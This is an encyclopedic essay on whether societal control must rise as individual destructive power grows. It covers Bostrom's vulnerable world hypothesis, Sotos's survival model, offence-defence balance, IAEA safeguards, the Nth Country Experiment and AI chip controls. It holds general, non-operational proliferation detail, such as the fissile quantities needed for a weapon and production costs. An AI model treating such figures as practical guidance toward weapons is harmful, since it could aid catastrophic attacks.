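# Individual destructive power and collective control: whether one should rise with the other, and what this means for AI

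## The argument that control must grow with individual power

Individual destructive power is the largest harm that one person or a small group can do with the tools, knowledge and materials available to them. Collective control is any means a society uses to limit harmful acts, such as restricting access to dangerous things, watching or deterring people, or limiting the damage an act can do. Writers on security, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly argued that control must grow as individual destructive power grows. They reason that once technology enables enough people to cause catastrophic harm, one of them will eventually do so if controls stay the same.

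The worry is older than today's AI. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not need the large facilities and rare materials that nuclear weapons require, and so would come within reach of individuals. The security technologist Bruce Schneier extended the point to technology in general in *Our Security Models Will Never Work* (2013), and the physician John Sotos expressed it as an equation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), arguing that at some level of technology, a civilization with today's weak policing and global governance will almost certainly be devastated. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that builds and sells AI, applied the worry to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*,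 taking Joy's warning as his starting point.

People who accept most of this argument still disagree about the remedy. Some want more control over people or technology, some would rather build defences, and others fear whoever holds that control more than they fear a lone attacker.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Technology raises both the harm that one person can do and the number of people able to do it.
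2. A small fraction of the people able to do catastrophic harm will try.
3. Defence does not keep pace with attack.
4. So collective control must increase, or the risk of catastrophe will rise.

The first premise makes two claims, that one person can do great harm and that many people can do it, and the argument needs both. Nuclear arsenals meet only the first condition. Sotos counts two people who can end technical civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Schneier gives baseball bats as an example of a weapon that is widely available but does little harm. Society can tolerate the occasional riot, so it lets anyone own a bat and has the police arrest whoever swings one in a riot. The danger arises when many people can do great harm, which Schneier expects to happen in the ordinary course of events: "today's Ph.D. theses are tomorrow's high-school science-fair projects."

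Amodei gives the fullest account of the second premise. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and he thinks people with one have tended to lack the other. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who would like to kill strangers mostly lacks the skill and patience. There have been exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will produce many more by giving the expert's ability to people with the loner's motive.

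Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection. The unskilled people who stand to gain most from AI help are erratic, and a biological attack suits them badly because it may take months, may well infect the attacker, and cannot easily be limited to chosen victims. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a different restraint on organized groups. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing would put at risk. So the fraction who will try is small, perhaps very small. Amodei answers that the motive "only has to materialize once". That is a fair reply if many people have the means and a single act is enough for a catastrophe. If either condition fails, the rarity of the motive is good protection, so the second premise cannot support the argument without the other two.

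### Needed, and worth imposing

The fourth line is a claim about means, that a society needs more control if it wants the risk of catastrophe not to rise. The premises do not establish whether anyone should impose that control. A speed limit of ten kilometres an hour would prevent almost all road deaths, but nobody proposes one because it would make travel absurdly slow.

In a passage that appears on the forum page *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. (Preventive policing means finding and stopping people before they commit a harmful act.) The reasons against include lost privacy and freedom, useful work that restrictions block, expense, and the chance that the controllers abuse what they have built. Some of these drawbacks are modest. Amodei reports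 that the filters Anthropic runs to catch requests related to biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. Other drawbacks, such as living under permanent surveillance, have no obvious unit of measurement.

Supporters of the argument tend to overlook that if the harm in question is the end of civilization, even a tiny reduction in its probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice. A government could then defend almost any measure by describing a large enough disaster. One safeguard is to ask for evidence that the particular measure lowers the probability, and by how much. Amodei takes roughly this approach to legislation. He would begin with rules that require AI companies to disclose what they find, and add narrower and stricter rules as evidence of specific dangers emerges, partly because ineffective rules provoke a backlash against rules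 that might work.

### One success against every attempt

The third premise relies on an asymmetry between attackers, who need to succeed only once, and defenders, who must stop every attempt. Suppose the police have a 99 percent chance of stopping any one attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that they stop them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If the number of attempts grows to 1,000, the police need a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one to keep the same overall chance.

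The slogan assumes that one success is ruinous, which is not true of most crimes, such as burglary. Schneier himself says that society has mostly won so far because attackers "can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system". Defenders also have an advantage within a single attempt, because the attacker has to complete every step and they need to stop only one. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of failure, succeeds about 3 percent of the time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats knowledge as one barrier among several, alongside motive, materials and organization, and leaves open whether the other barriers will also fall as AI makes knowledge easier to get.

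The net effect of these considerations for a given technology depends on its offence-defence balance, which is how much harm attackers can do for a given effort, compared with how much effort defenders need to prevent or repair it. The term comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), broadened the definition to cover cyberattacks and other conflicts where success is a matter of degree and depends partly on luck. They also showed that the balance can shift as both sides invest more.

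They point out that a balance between attack and defence exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The claim that technology favours attack is therefore too vague to assess unless we know the technology, the kind of attack and the target.

Schneier does make the general claim. He argues that attackers adopt new tools first, that bureaucracy and law do not slow them down, and that destroying a thing is easier than protecting or rebuilding it. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think AI itself favors neither side, but they expect attackers often to have the easier task because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than covering them all. These tendencies are plausible but have rarely been measured.

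*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents competed in live hacking contests, attacking their opponents' systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, the experiment found no statistically significant difference between the agents' success at defending and at breaking in. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, and a contest leaves out real-world delays, such as a hospital taking months to install a security fix. Still, the result is enough to show that an attacker's advantage is not inevitable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that a favourable balance helps only defenders who invest in defence.

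The outlook is worse in biology, where offence currently has the advantage and AI may increase it, according to one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Amodei explains that a contagious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organized quickly across huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defence could keep up given enough investment. The third premise therefore looks true of some technologies, doubtful for others and unsettled for most, so the strength of the whole argument varies by technology.

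### From punishment to prevention

Schneier's 2013 essay describes what a society does when the third premise holds. Ordinary security works "after the fact". The law lets people keep most dangerous objects and punishes those who misuse them. This works only while society can absorb the misuse. When it no longer can, governments turn to "before-the-fact" measures, which Schneier divides into general surveillance, to catch people before they act, and specific bans on the technologies they would use. Such bans already cover drugs, explosives, munitions and biological agents. Schneier expects broad prohibitions, constant surveillance and pre-emptive arrest to become normal as individual destructive power grows.

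He also expects them to fail. Preventive measures keep dangerous tools from amateurs better than from professionals, and no security is perfect. In a connected world anyone alive could be an attacker, so safety depends on the least controlled person in the least controlled country. He argues that as the population grows and attacks get easier, the chance that someone carries one out approaches certainty. A frightened public could accept a police state and still be destroyed.

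Schneier accepts the argument's premises and agrees that people will demand more control, but he denies that control will achieve what they want from it. He recommends resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. He says that large attacks will come and that societies can survive more than people expect, as the United States survived Hurricane Katrina's devastation of New Orleans. But after Katrina the rest of the country was intact and could send help, whereas a pandemic might leave no unharmed region to do so. Schneier seems to recognize this weakness, since he concedes that resilience may do no more than gain time. By 2022 he was more pessimistic, writing in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that technology could reach a point where a small group is able to destroy the species, and that some group would eventually do so if it could.

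"Sooner or later" is a claim about probability, and it is worth knowing how soon.

### Sotos's model

Sotos modeled how long technical civilizations last, here or on other planets, once many individuals can end them. E is the number of actors who control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that each actor uses it in a given year, whether from malice, folly or accident. He assumes that the actors behave independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use ends the civilization.

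Take one actor in one year. The chance that nothing happens is 1 − P. For E independent actors the chance that nothing happens is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times, and over y years it is

(1 − P)^(E × y).

To find the median survival time, the number of years after which the odds of survival have fallen to one half, set this expression equal to 0.5 and solve for y:

y = ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P).

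The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P when P is small, and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7.

Sotos estimated E from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. He searched for articles indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015 and found about 585,000 publications with some 1.56 million distinct author names. Of these names, 179,765 appeared on five or more articles. He used these authors as a stand-in for the people who could exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if somebody discovered one. If we round their number to 180,000 and assume that each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using the technique, E × P is 0.018, and 0.7 divided by 0.018 is about 39 years.

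A median is a lenient standard, since few people would accept even odds on the end of civilization. Sotos suggests that planners look instead at the time until the accumulated risk reaches 1 percent. That time is about one seventieth of the median, or roughly seven months with 180,000 actors.

| Actors (E) | Yearly chance per actor (P) | E × P | Median survival | Time to a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
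| 2 | 0.00035 | 0.0007 | 1,000 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 700 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.018 | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1,800,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.18 | 3.9 years | 3 weeks |
| 1,800,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.018 | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 700 years | 10 years |

The rows with 1.8 million actors give an exact version of the claim that control must match power. Survival depends only on the product E × P. If E rises tenfold, the median falls to a tenth, and only a tenfold fall in P can restore it. If the number of actors rose from two to 180,000, the yearly chance per actor would have to drop from about one in 2,900 to about one in 260 million to keep the median at 1,000 years. Sotos bases the last row on a future in which a million hospital staff routinely write custom viruses for cancer patients.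 He doubts that human nature permits a P that low.

### What the assumptions do to the result

The 39-year figure is not a forecast. Its weakest assumption is that authorship indicates ability. Sotos defines E to count only people who command the whole chain, from making the weapon to delivering it in sufficient quantity. That is why he puts E for nuclear weapons at about two, although their designs are comparatively well known. Having written five articles on genetic techniques shows only laboratory experience, and he concedes that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. The destructive technique is itself hypothetical. Still, the number shows how many people already have skills that a discovery could turn into that kind of power.

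AI could also make the same proxy too small, by adding capable people who have never published anything. Amodei's point about motive and ability is a problem for the model here, because it implies that E and P are linked. Sotos allows for separate groups, each with its own E and P, and adds their risks together. If 1.8 million newcomers joined the 180,000 experts, and each newcomer were ten times as likely as an expert to carry out the act, the number of actors would grow elevenfold while the yearly risk grew about a hundredfold, from 0.018 to 1.82. Control that grew only in line with the number of actors would therefore fall well short if wider access brought in worse-motivated people.

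The 39-year figure assumes that E and P stay constant. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, object that technological civilizations keep changing, and they let both quantities grow. Their paper is an unfinished draft with open questions in its equations, so its dates are weak evidence, but Sotos's formulas confirm that growth shortens the time to catastrophe. The 39 years fall to 29 if E grows by 2 percent a year, and to fewer than eight if E doubles every two years. At that faster rate, a single improvement in control does not last. A tenfold cut in P lowers the yearly risk, but growth in E cancels the reduction within seven years.

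Smaller disasters could also reduce the risk. Shovelain and Turchin think they would probably come before the largest one and might halt the dangerous technology. Sotos leaves such near misses out, but a failed attack that killed thousands would presumably lower E or P by changing laws, budgets and habits.

The model also assumes that actors behave independently. Real actors work in laboratories where colleagues notice what they do, and they imitate one another. If the same events prompt many attackers at once, attacks cluster, and more years pass without an attack than the model predicts for the same average P. Uncertainty about P has a similar effect. Suppose P is equally likely to be twice the assumed value or practically zero. The chance of surviving 39 years is then about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent when the model uses the average value. This is less reassuring than it seems,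 because the improvement comes entirely from the case in which there was hardly any danger. If P is double the assumed value, the chance of survival is only 25 percent.

Variation between individuals lowers the chance of survival. Suppose one of the 180,000 people learned the technique in order to use it, so that this person's P is 1. The chance that everybody refrains for a year is then zero, and the median survival time also falls to zero, however good the character of the other 179,999. This result relies on Sotos's assumption that the weapon never fails, whereas a real fanatic might bungle the attack. A measure that halves the average inclination to violence, such as better mental health care, may leave this person exactly as dangerous as before. Survival then depends on someone finding the person, the means staying out of reach, or the attack doing less harm than intended.

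### Three places to apply control

Those alternatives mark out the places where a society can act. To see all of them in one expression, add a third quantity to Sotos's two. Let H be the chance that an attempt, once made, causes a catastrophe. For small values the yearly risk is then about

E × P × H.

Sotos's model has no H. It assumes that the technology always works, and it treats better defences as a way to lower E, because an actor whose weapon no longer threatens civilization is no longer counted. Giving defences their own term doesn't change the mathematics, but it makes the choice among kinds of control easier to see. Control over access lowers E, control over people lowers P, and control over effects lowers the harm of each attempt and therefore H.

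*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences by the stage of a disaster at which they act: prevention, response and resilience. Controls on access and on people both belong to prevention, while response and resilience act on effects. If the layers multiply, halving the risk at any one of them halves the total (see the encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth*). So when E rises tenfold, something must fall tenfold to offset it, but it need not be P. A society could leave people exactly as free and unwatched as they were and make each attempt a tenth as likely to end in catastrophe. The argument therefore still shows that control in the broad sense must increase, but not that surveillance must.

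Control over access works best where there is a control point, meaning a material, machine, service or supplier that an attacker needs and someone can guard. It stops determined individuals without anyone having to identify them. But it also burdens everyone else who has a use for what is restricted, including defenders. Corsi and colleagues note that restricting access holds back protective applications.

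Control over people includes informers and cameras, but also training and fail-safe equipment, which lower the part of P that comes from accidents and incompetence. Malice is harder to prevent, since deterrence does little against someone who expects to die. Sotos says it is unknown whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could bring P to zero.

Control over effects means limiting harm through measures such as vaccines, repaired software, cleaner indoor air and spare capacity. It doesn't require the attacker's cooperation or a list of suspects. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) gives a reason to take it seriously even against "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. Whether a procedure is ruinous depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of nature.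 For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population does little in another that already has the antibodies. Nielsen worries that markets undersupply this kind of protection because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

Sotos is sceptical that the effects of an attack can be contained, at least in biology. There may be a very large number of possible biological attacks, each needing its own remedy. Even a known remedy must be manufactured, perhaps in billions of doses, and given to people before the disease takes hold. Governments must also decide in time to use it, so an attacker could target their decision-making too.

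The choice depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Where defenders can blunt an attack for less than it costs to mount, control over effects is the natural first choice, because it spares society most of the burdens of the other two kinds of control. Where no affordable defence is good enough, society has to act before an attack is attempted. Amodei reasons this way about biology, writing that until the balance improves, "preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense". Prevention can still mean guarding materials or services, if a control point exists. The case for watching people is strongest where effective defence is too expensive, nothing an attacker needs can be guarded, and many people are able to act. These circumstances are much narrower than the four-line argument suggests, and even then the people doing the watching may be the greater danger.

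The balance between attackers and defenders can also change. Research can improve it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the same work may help attackers, since both sides can use a tool that finds software flaws. Who gets access to such a tool first therefore affects which side it helps more.

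## Nuclear weapons: controlling materials instead of people

Nuclear weapons fit the third premise, that defence does not keep pace with attack, about as well as any technology could. Nobody has an affordable defence against a large nuclear attack, and one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. Yet governments have kept the bomb away from individuals without watching whole populations, mostly by guarding the materials that a bomb requires.

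The number of actors with nuclear weapons has stayed very small. Nine states had about 12,187 of them at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. No private group has ever shown that it had a nuclear weapon. Sotos's count of two is lower than nine because it covers only the leaders whose arsenals could end civilization.

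### The Nth Country Experiment

Secrecy about the design cannot be the main reason. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how far capable newcomers could get without secret information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the records released by the US government.

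The laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, one that would affect a small nation's foreign relations even if it built only a few. They could use published literature, plus unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

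The laboratory expected this to take a year. The physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design went through a "hypothetical test" on paper in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then briefed officials without knowing whether the design would have worked. They learned the answer after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

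The physicists were not typical. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also built nothing and assumed that their imaginary country already had the laboratories and factories it needed. The experiment therefore did not test practical manufacturing skills, which Frank thought were much harder to pass on than blueprints. Outsiders have to take the verdict on trust, because Livermore judged its own experiment and the Department of Energy still withholds the technical conclusions.

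Still, the result is good evidence that a government of modest means could solve the design problem with a few talented people. But it would also need plutonium, and an appendix to the laboratory's report identified producing it as the major expense. The appendix estimated that the necessary plants would cost about $60 million to build, more than half a billion in today's dollars, and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought a terrorist group could build a weapon, but only if it had great technical skill and "a lot of resources".

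### Why the material is a control point

Every nuclear explosive needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The most common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, as Friess, Kütt and colleagues explain. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and raising that share takes an industrial enrichment plant. Plutonium comes from reactors, and separating it from used fuel takes another large plant.

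Nielsen calculates that electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000, so the expense of a bomb must come from something else. He considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

Fissile material is also a good control point because inspectors can weigh it, determine its composition and detect its radiation. Few people outside weapons programmes have any use for it in concentrated form, since most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to much lower levels. Restricting it therefore inconveniences the public little, unlike restricting something that millions of people use at work.

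Governments still restrict information about nuclear weapons. American law treated whatever the three physicists designed as secret from the moment they wrote it down, even though they had started from public sources. That secrecy probably still slows some people down. But a government can guard a store of plutonium even when the relevant physics is in published textbooks that it can't recall.

### How safeguards account for it

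The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear facilities, describes their design and reports how much material each one holds. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal the stock at the end. Inspectors visit to compare these records with their own measurements. Between visits, they use seals and cameras to help keep track of material they have already measured, a practice called maintaining continuity of knowledge.

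The agency judges the size of a discrepancy against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency considers uranium highly enriched if at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives one month as the agency's goal for detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

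These amounts are small compared with the world's stocks. At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not been through a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Eight kilograms is about one part in 70,000 of that plutonium. If a plant processes eight tonnes a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone could miss a theft that large, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras, and plants need guards.

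The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. These inspections are extensive, but they affect almost nobody outside a small industry.

It also leaves out most of the weapons material. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency does not have access to all nuclear facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Fissile material stocks*, about 1,100 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are in weapons or available for weapon programmes. Most highly enriched uranium is therefore guarded by the government that holds it, with little outside checking.

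### Thefts, losses and missing knowledge

The IAEA also keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material escaped regulatory control. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only about 14 percent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the rest involved other radioactive or contaminated material, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The agency linked 359 incidents to likely trafficking or malicious use, but it could not determine the intent behind about a quarter of all incidents.

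Thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material account for 730 of the incidents, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026). Nearly 70 percent of the thefts reported in the past decade happened during authorized transport. Police and customs seizures of nuclear material that could potentially be used in weapons have mostly involved grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. A few grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so nothing in the known record since 1994 comes close to enough stolen material for a bomb.

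The known record may be incomplete. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes that the database depends on voluntary reports from 145 states. A government may not have noticed a loss, or may not want to admit one. Nobody knows how many sales have succeeded, because the known sales are mostly ones that failed. A few seized grams might also be a sample from a larger stock. The long absence of kilogram seizures is encouraging, but it could also mean that smugglers have become better at hiding.

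Accounting for nuclear material can break down quickly, as it did in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and had verified nearly all of it. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, the stock would contain about ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, and by November 2025 the agency no longer had a continuous record of the material at the affected sites.

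In November 2026 inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had gone seventeen months without verification, although the goal is to detect a diversion within one month. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the attacks began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). So inspectors cannot always find an enrichment plant without the state's help, even though enrichment takes industrial equipment.

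This worry is mainly about what Iran's government might do, rather than about individuals. But it shows that material control depends on states to keep the material away from private groups and to let others check that they have done so, neither of which is guaranteed in a war.

### What deterrence explains

Material control does not explain why the nine states that already have nuclear weapons have refrained from using them since 1945. A common explanation is deterrence: each government expects that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw the distinction clearly. Deterrence restrains the intentions of states, while control of materials limits the capabilities of terrorists and other "rogue actors" whose behaviour is harder to predict. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google,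 and Alexandr Wang co-founded the AI data company Scale AI.)

In the terms of the previous section, material control keeps E low, and deterrence lowers P for the few actors who remain. Deterrence works only against an opponent who can be located and has something to lose. Material control works even against a group that meets neither condition, because the group cannot make a bomb without fissile material.

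The two overlap, however, because a government may guard its material more carefully if it expects retaliation for a bomb that somebody else built with it. States also stay non-nuclear for reasons that have little to do with scarce uranium, such as alliances with nuclear powers and the threat of sanctions. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, but safeguards do not explain the whole difference. The case for material control is stronger for private groups, although nobody knows how many would have built a bomb if they could have obtained the material, and some of the safety may come from a lack of serious attempts.

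Neither kind of restraint has made defence stronger than attack. If a defender intercepted 95 percent of 200 incoming warheads, ten would still get through, and the attacker could send more. H therefore stays high in the previous section's expression for risk.

In 1972 the superpowers even agreed to limit their defences by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that both sides feared a good missile shield would upset the balance of deterrence, so they chose to preserve their mutual vulnerability. A side that believed it could survive retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and the other side, fearing this, might strike early. Lowering H could therefore raise P. The United States left the treaty in 2002. The reasoning behind the treaty has an obvious weakness, since mutual vulnerability leaves everyone exposed if a leader is irrational or a warning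 system gives a false alarm. A world with a few nuclear governments has lived with that risk for decades, but the risk would be intolerable if 180,000 people had the same power.

### The comparison with AI chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, and cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used on a model and its scores on standard tests. If dangerous AI requires a lot of computing, governments could control it by controlling the chips.

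AI chips do have physical similarities to nuclear materials. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and most of the chips sit in large data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily find. They propose inspections, licences for sales and transfers, and cameras that reveal tampering, much like those that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors could count the chips in a building and compare the total with sales records.

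In some respects chips would be easier to control than uranium. A chip could estimate its location by timing signals from several known points, then shut down if it were moved to a forbidden country. It could also require regular permission from its supplier to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that these features would reduce the number of working chips smugglers could deliver, not that they would be perfectly secure. Stolen chips also become outdated within years, whereas stolen uranium keeps indefinitely.

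The greatest practical difference between chips and plutonium is that chips have far more legitimate uses. Hospitals, banks, universities and software companies all want them, so strict rationing would disrupt far more legitimate work than strict control of plutonium does. Users can also rent computing over the internet without owning a chip. A seller who knows where every chip is may still not know what customers are doing with them, so controlling hardware would also require some checks on customers.

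These other uses also shape how governments control chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow a rival state rather than to stop lone attackers. In December 2025 President Trump announced an arrangement that is hard to imagine for plutonium. He said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

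Hendrycks and colleagues also propose deterrence between states. They expect rival powers to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, with methods ranging from covert hacking to, in the extreme, attacks on data centres. This might conflict with their plan to track chips. In Iran, military strikes badly damaged enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that had shown where the uranium was. A government whose data centres had been attacked would also have good reason to hide the next ones and keep inspectors out.

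A more basic problem is that the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a significant quantity doesn't. More computing tends to produce a better model, as the correlation cited by Hendrycks and colleagues shows, but that doesn't determine how much computing a particular capability will need in future. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10,000 chips to train would take about 160 of the same chips four years later.

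By the same estimate, chip controls that held an attacker to a tenth of the chips would delay a given capability by about 27 months. Epoch AI's range for the halving time, about five to fourteen months, puts the delay between roughly a year and a half and four years. Defenders could do a lot with that time. But an attacker who obtains a copy of a trained model can skip the training, and running a model takes far fewer chips than creating it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and propose guarding the models and building safeguards into AI services, as well as tracking the chips.

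## Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb made from ordinary household materials, without plutonium or enriched uranium. He argues that because there would be no scarce material to guard, a society could survive only by watching people closely enough to stop them before they used such a bomb.

### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

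The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. He was annoyed because he had just read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford, often called the father of nuclear physics, considered atomic energy "moonshine". Bostrom imagines that the physics had been different, and that Szilard had realized anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes".

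Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. So he enlists Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and they convince President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government closes the university physics departments without giving a reason. Many physicists lose their jobs and wonder what is so dangerous about their subject, and some of them work it out. Others abroad make the same discovery independently.

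The government could instead restrict the ingredients. It couldn't eliminate metal, but it could ban glass production and confiscate batteries, at least once the loss of a few cities had changed public opinion. Some people would hide their batteries, and pieces of glass would remain for a long time. Bostrom imagines executions on the spot for possession, big rewards for informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, and many cities are still destroyed. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, countries break up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together another bomb. The survivors' descendants face the same danger once they relearn how to make glass and electricity.

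As far as anyone knows, no such shortcut exists. But physicists in 1933 could not have known that, and their policies did not make fissile material hard to produce. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky and asks what could protect it next time.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Stated more exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order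 like today's, which has three features:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
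3. **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen percent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, and as a share of population it is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

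The general worry goes back at least to the first atomic bombs. The encyclopedia entry *vulnerable world hypothesis* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as arguably containing an early version.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which a world can be vulnerable. The kind that involves individuals, a Type-1 vulnerability, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that does more harm per use can create this vulnerability even if it is somewhat harder to use.

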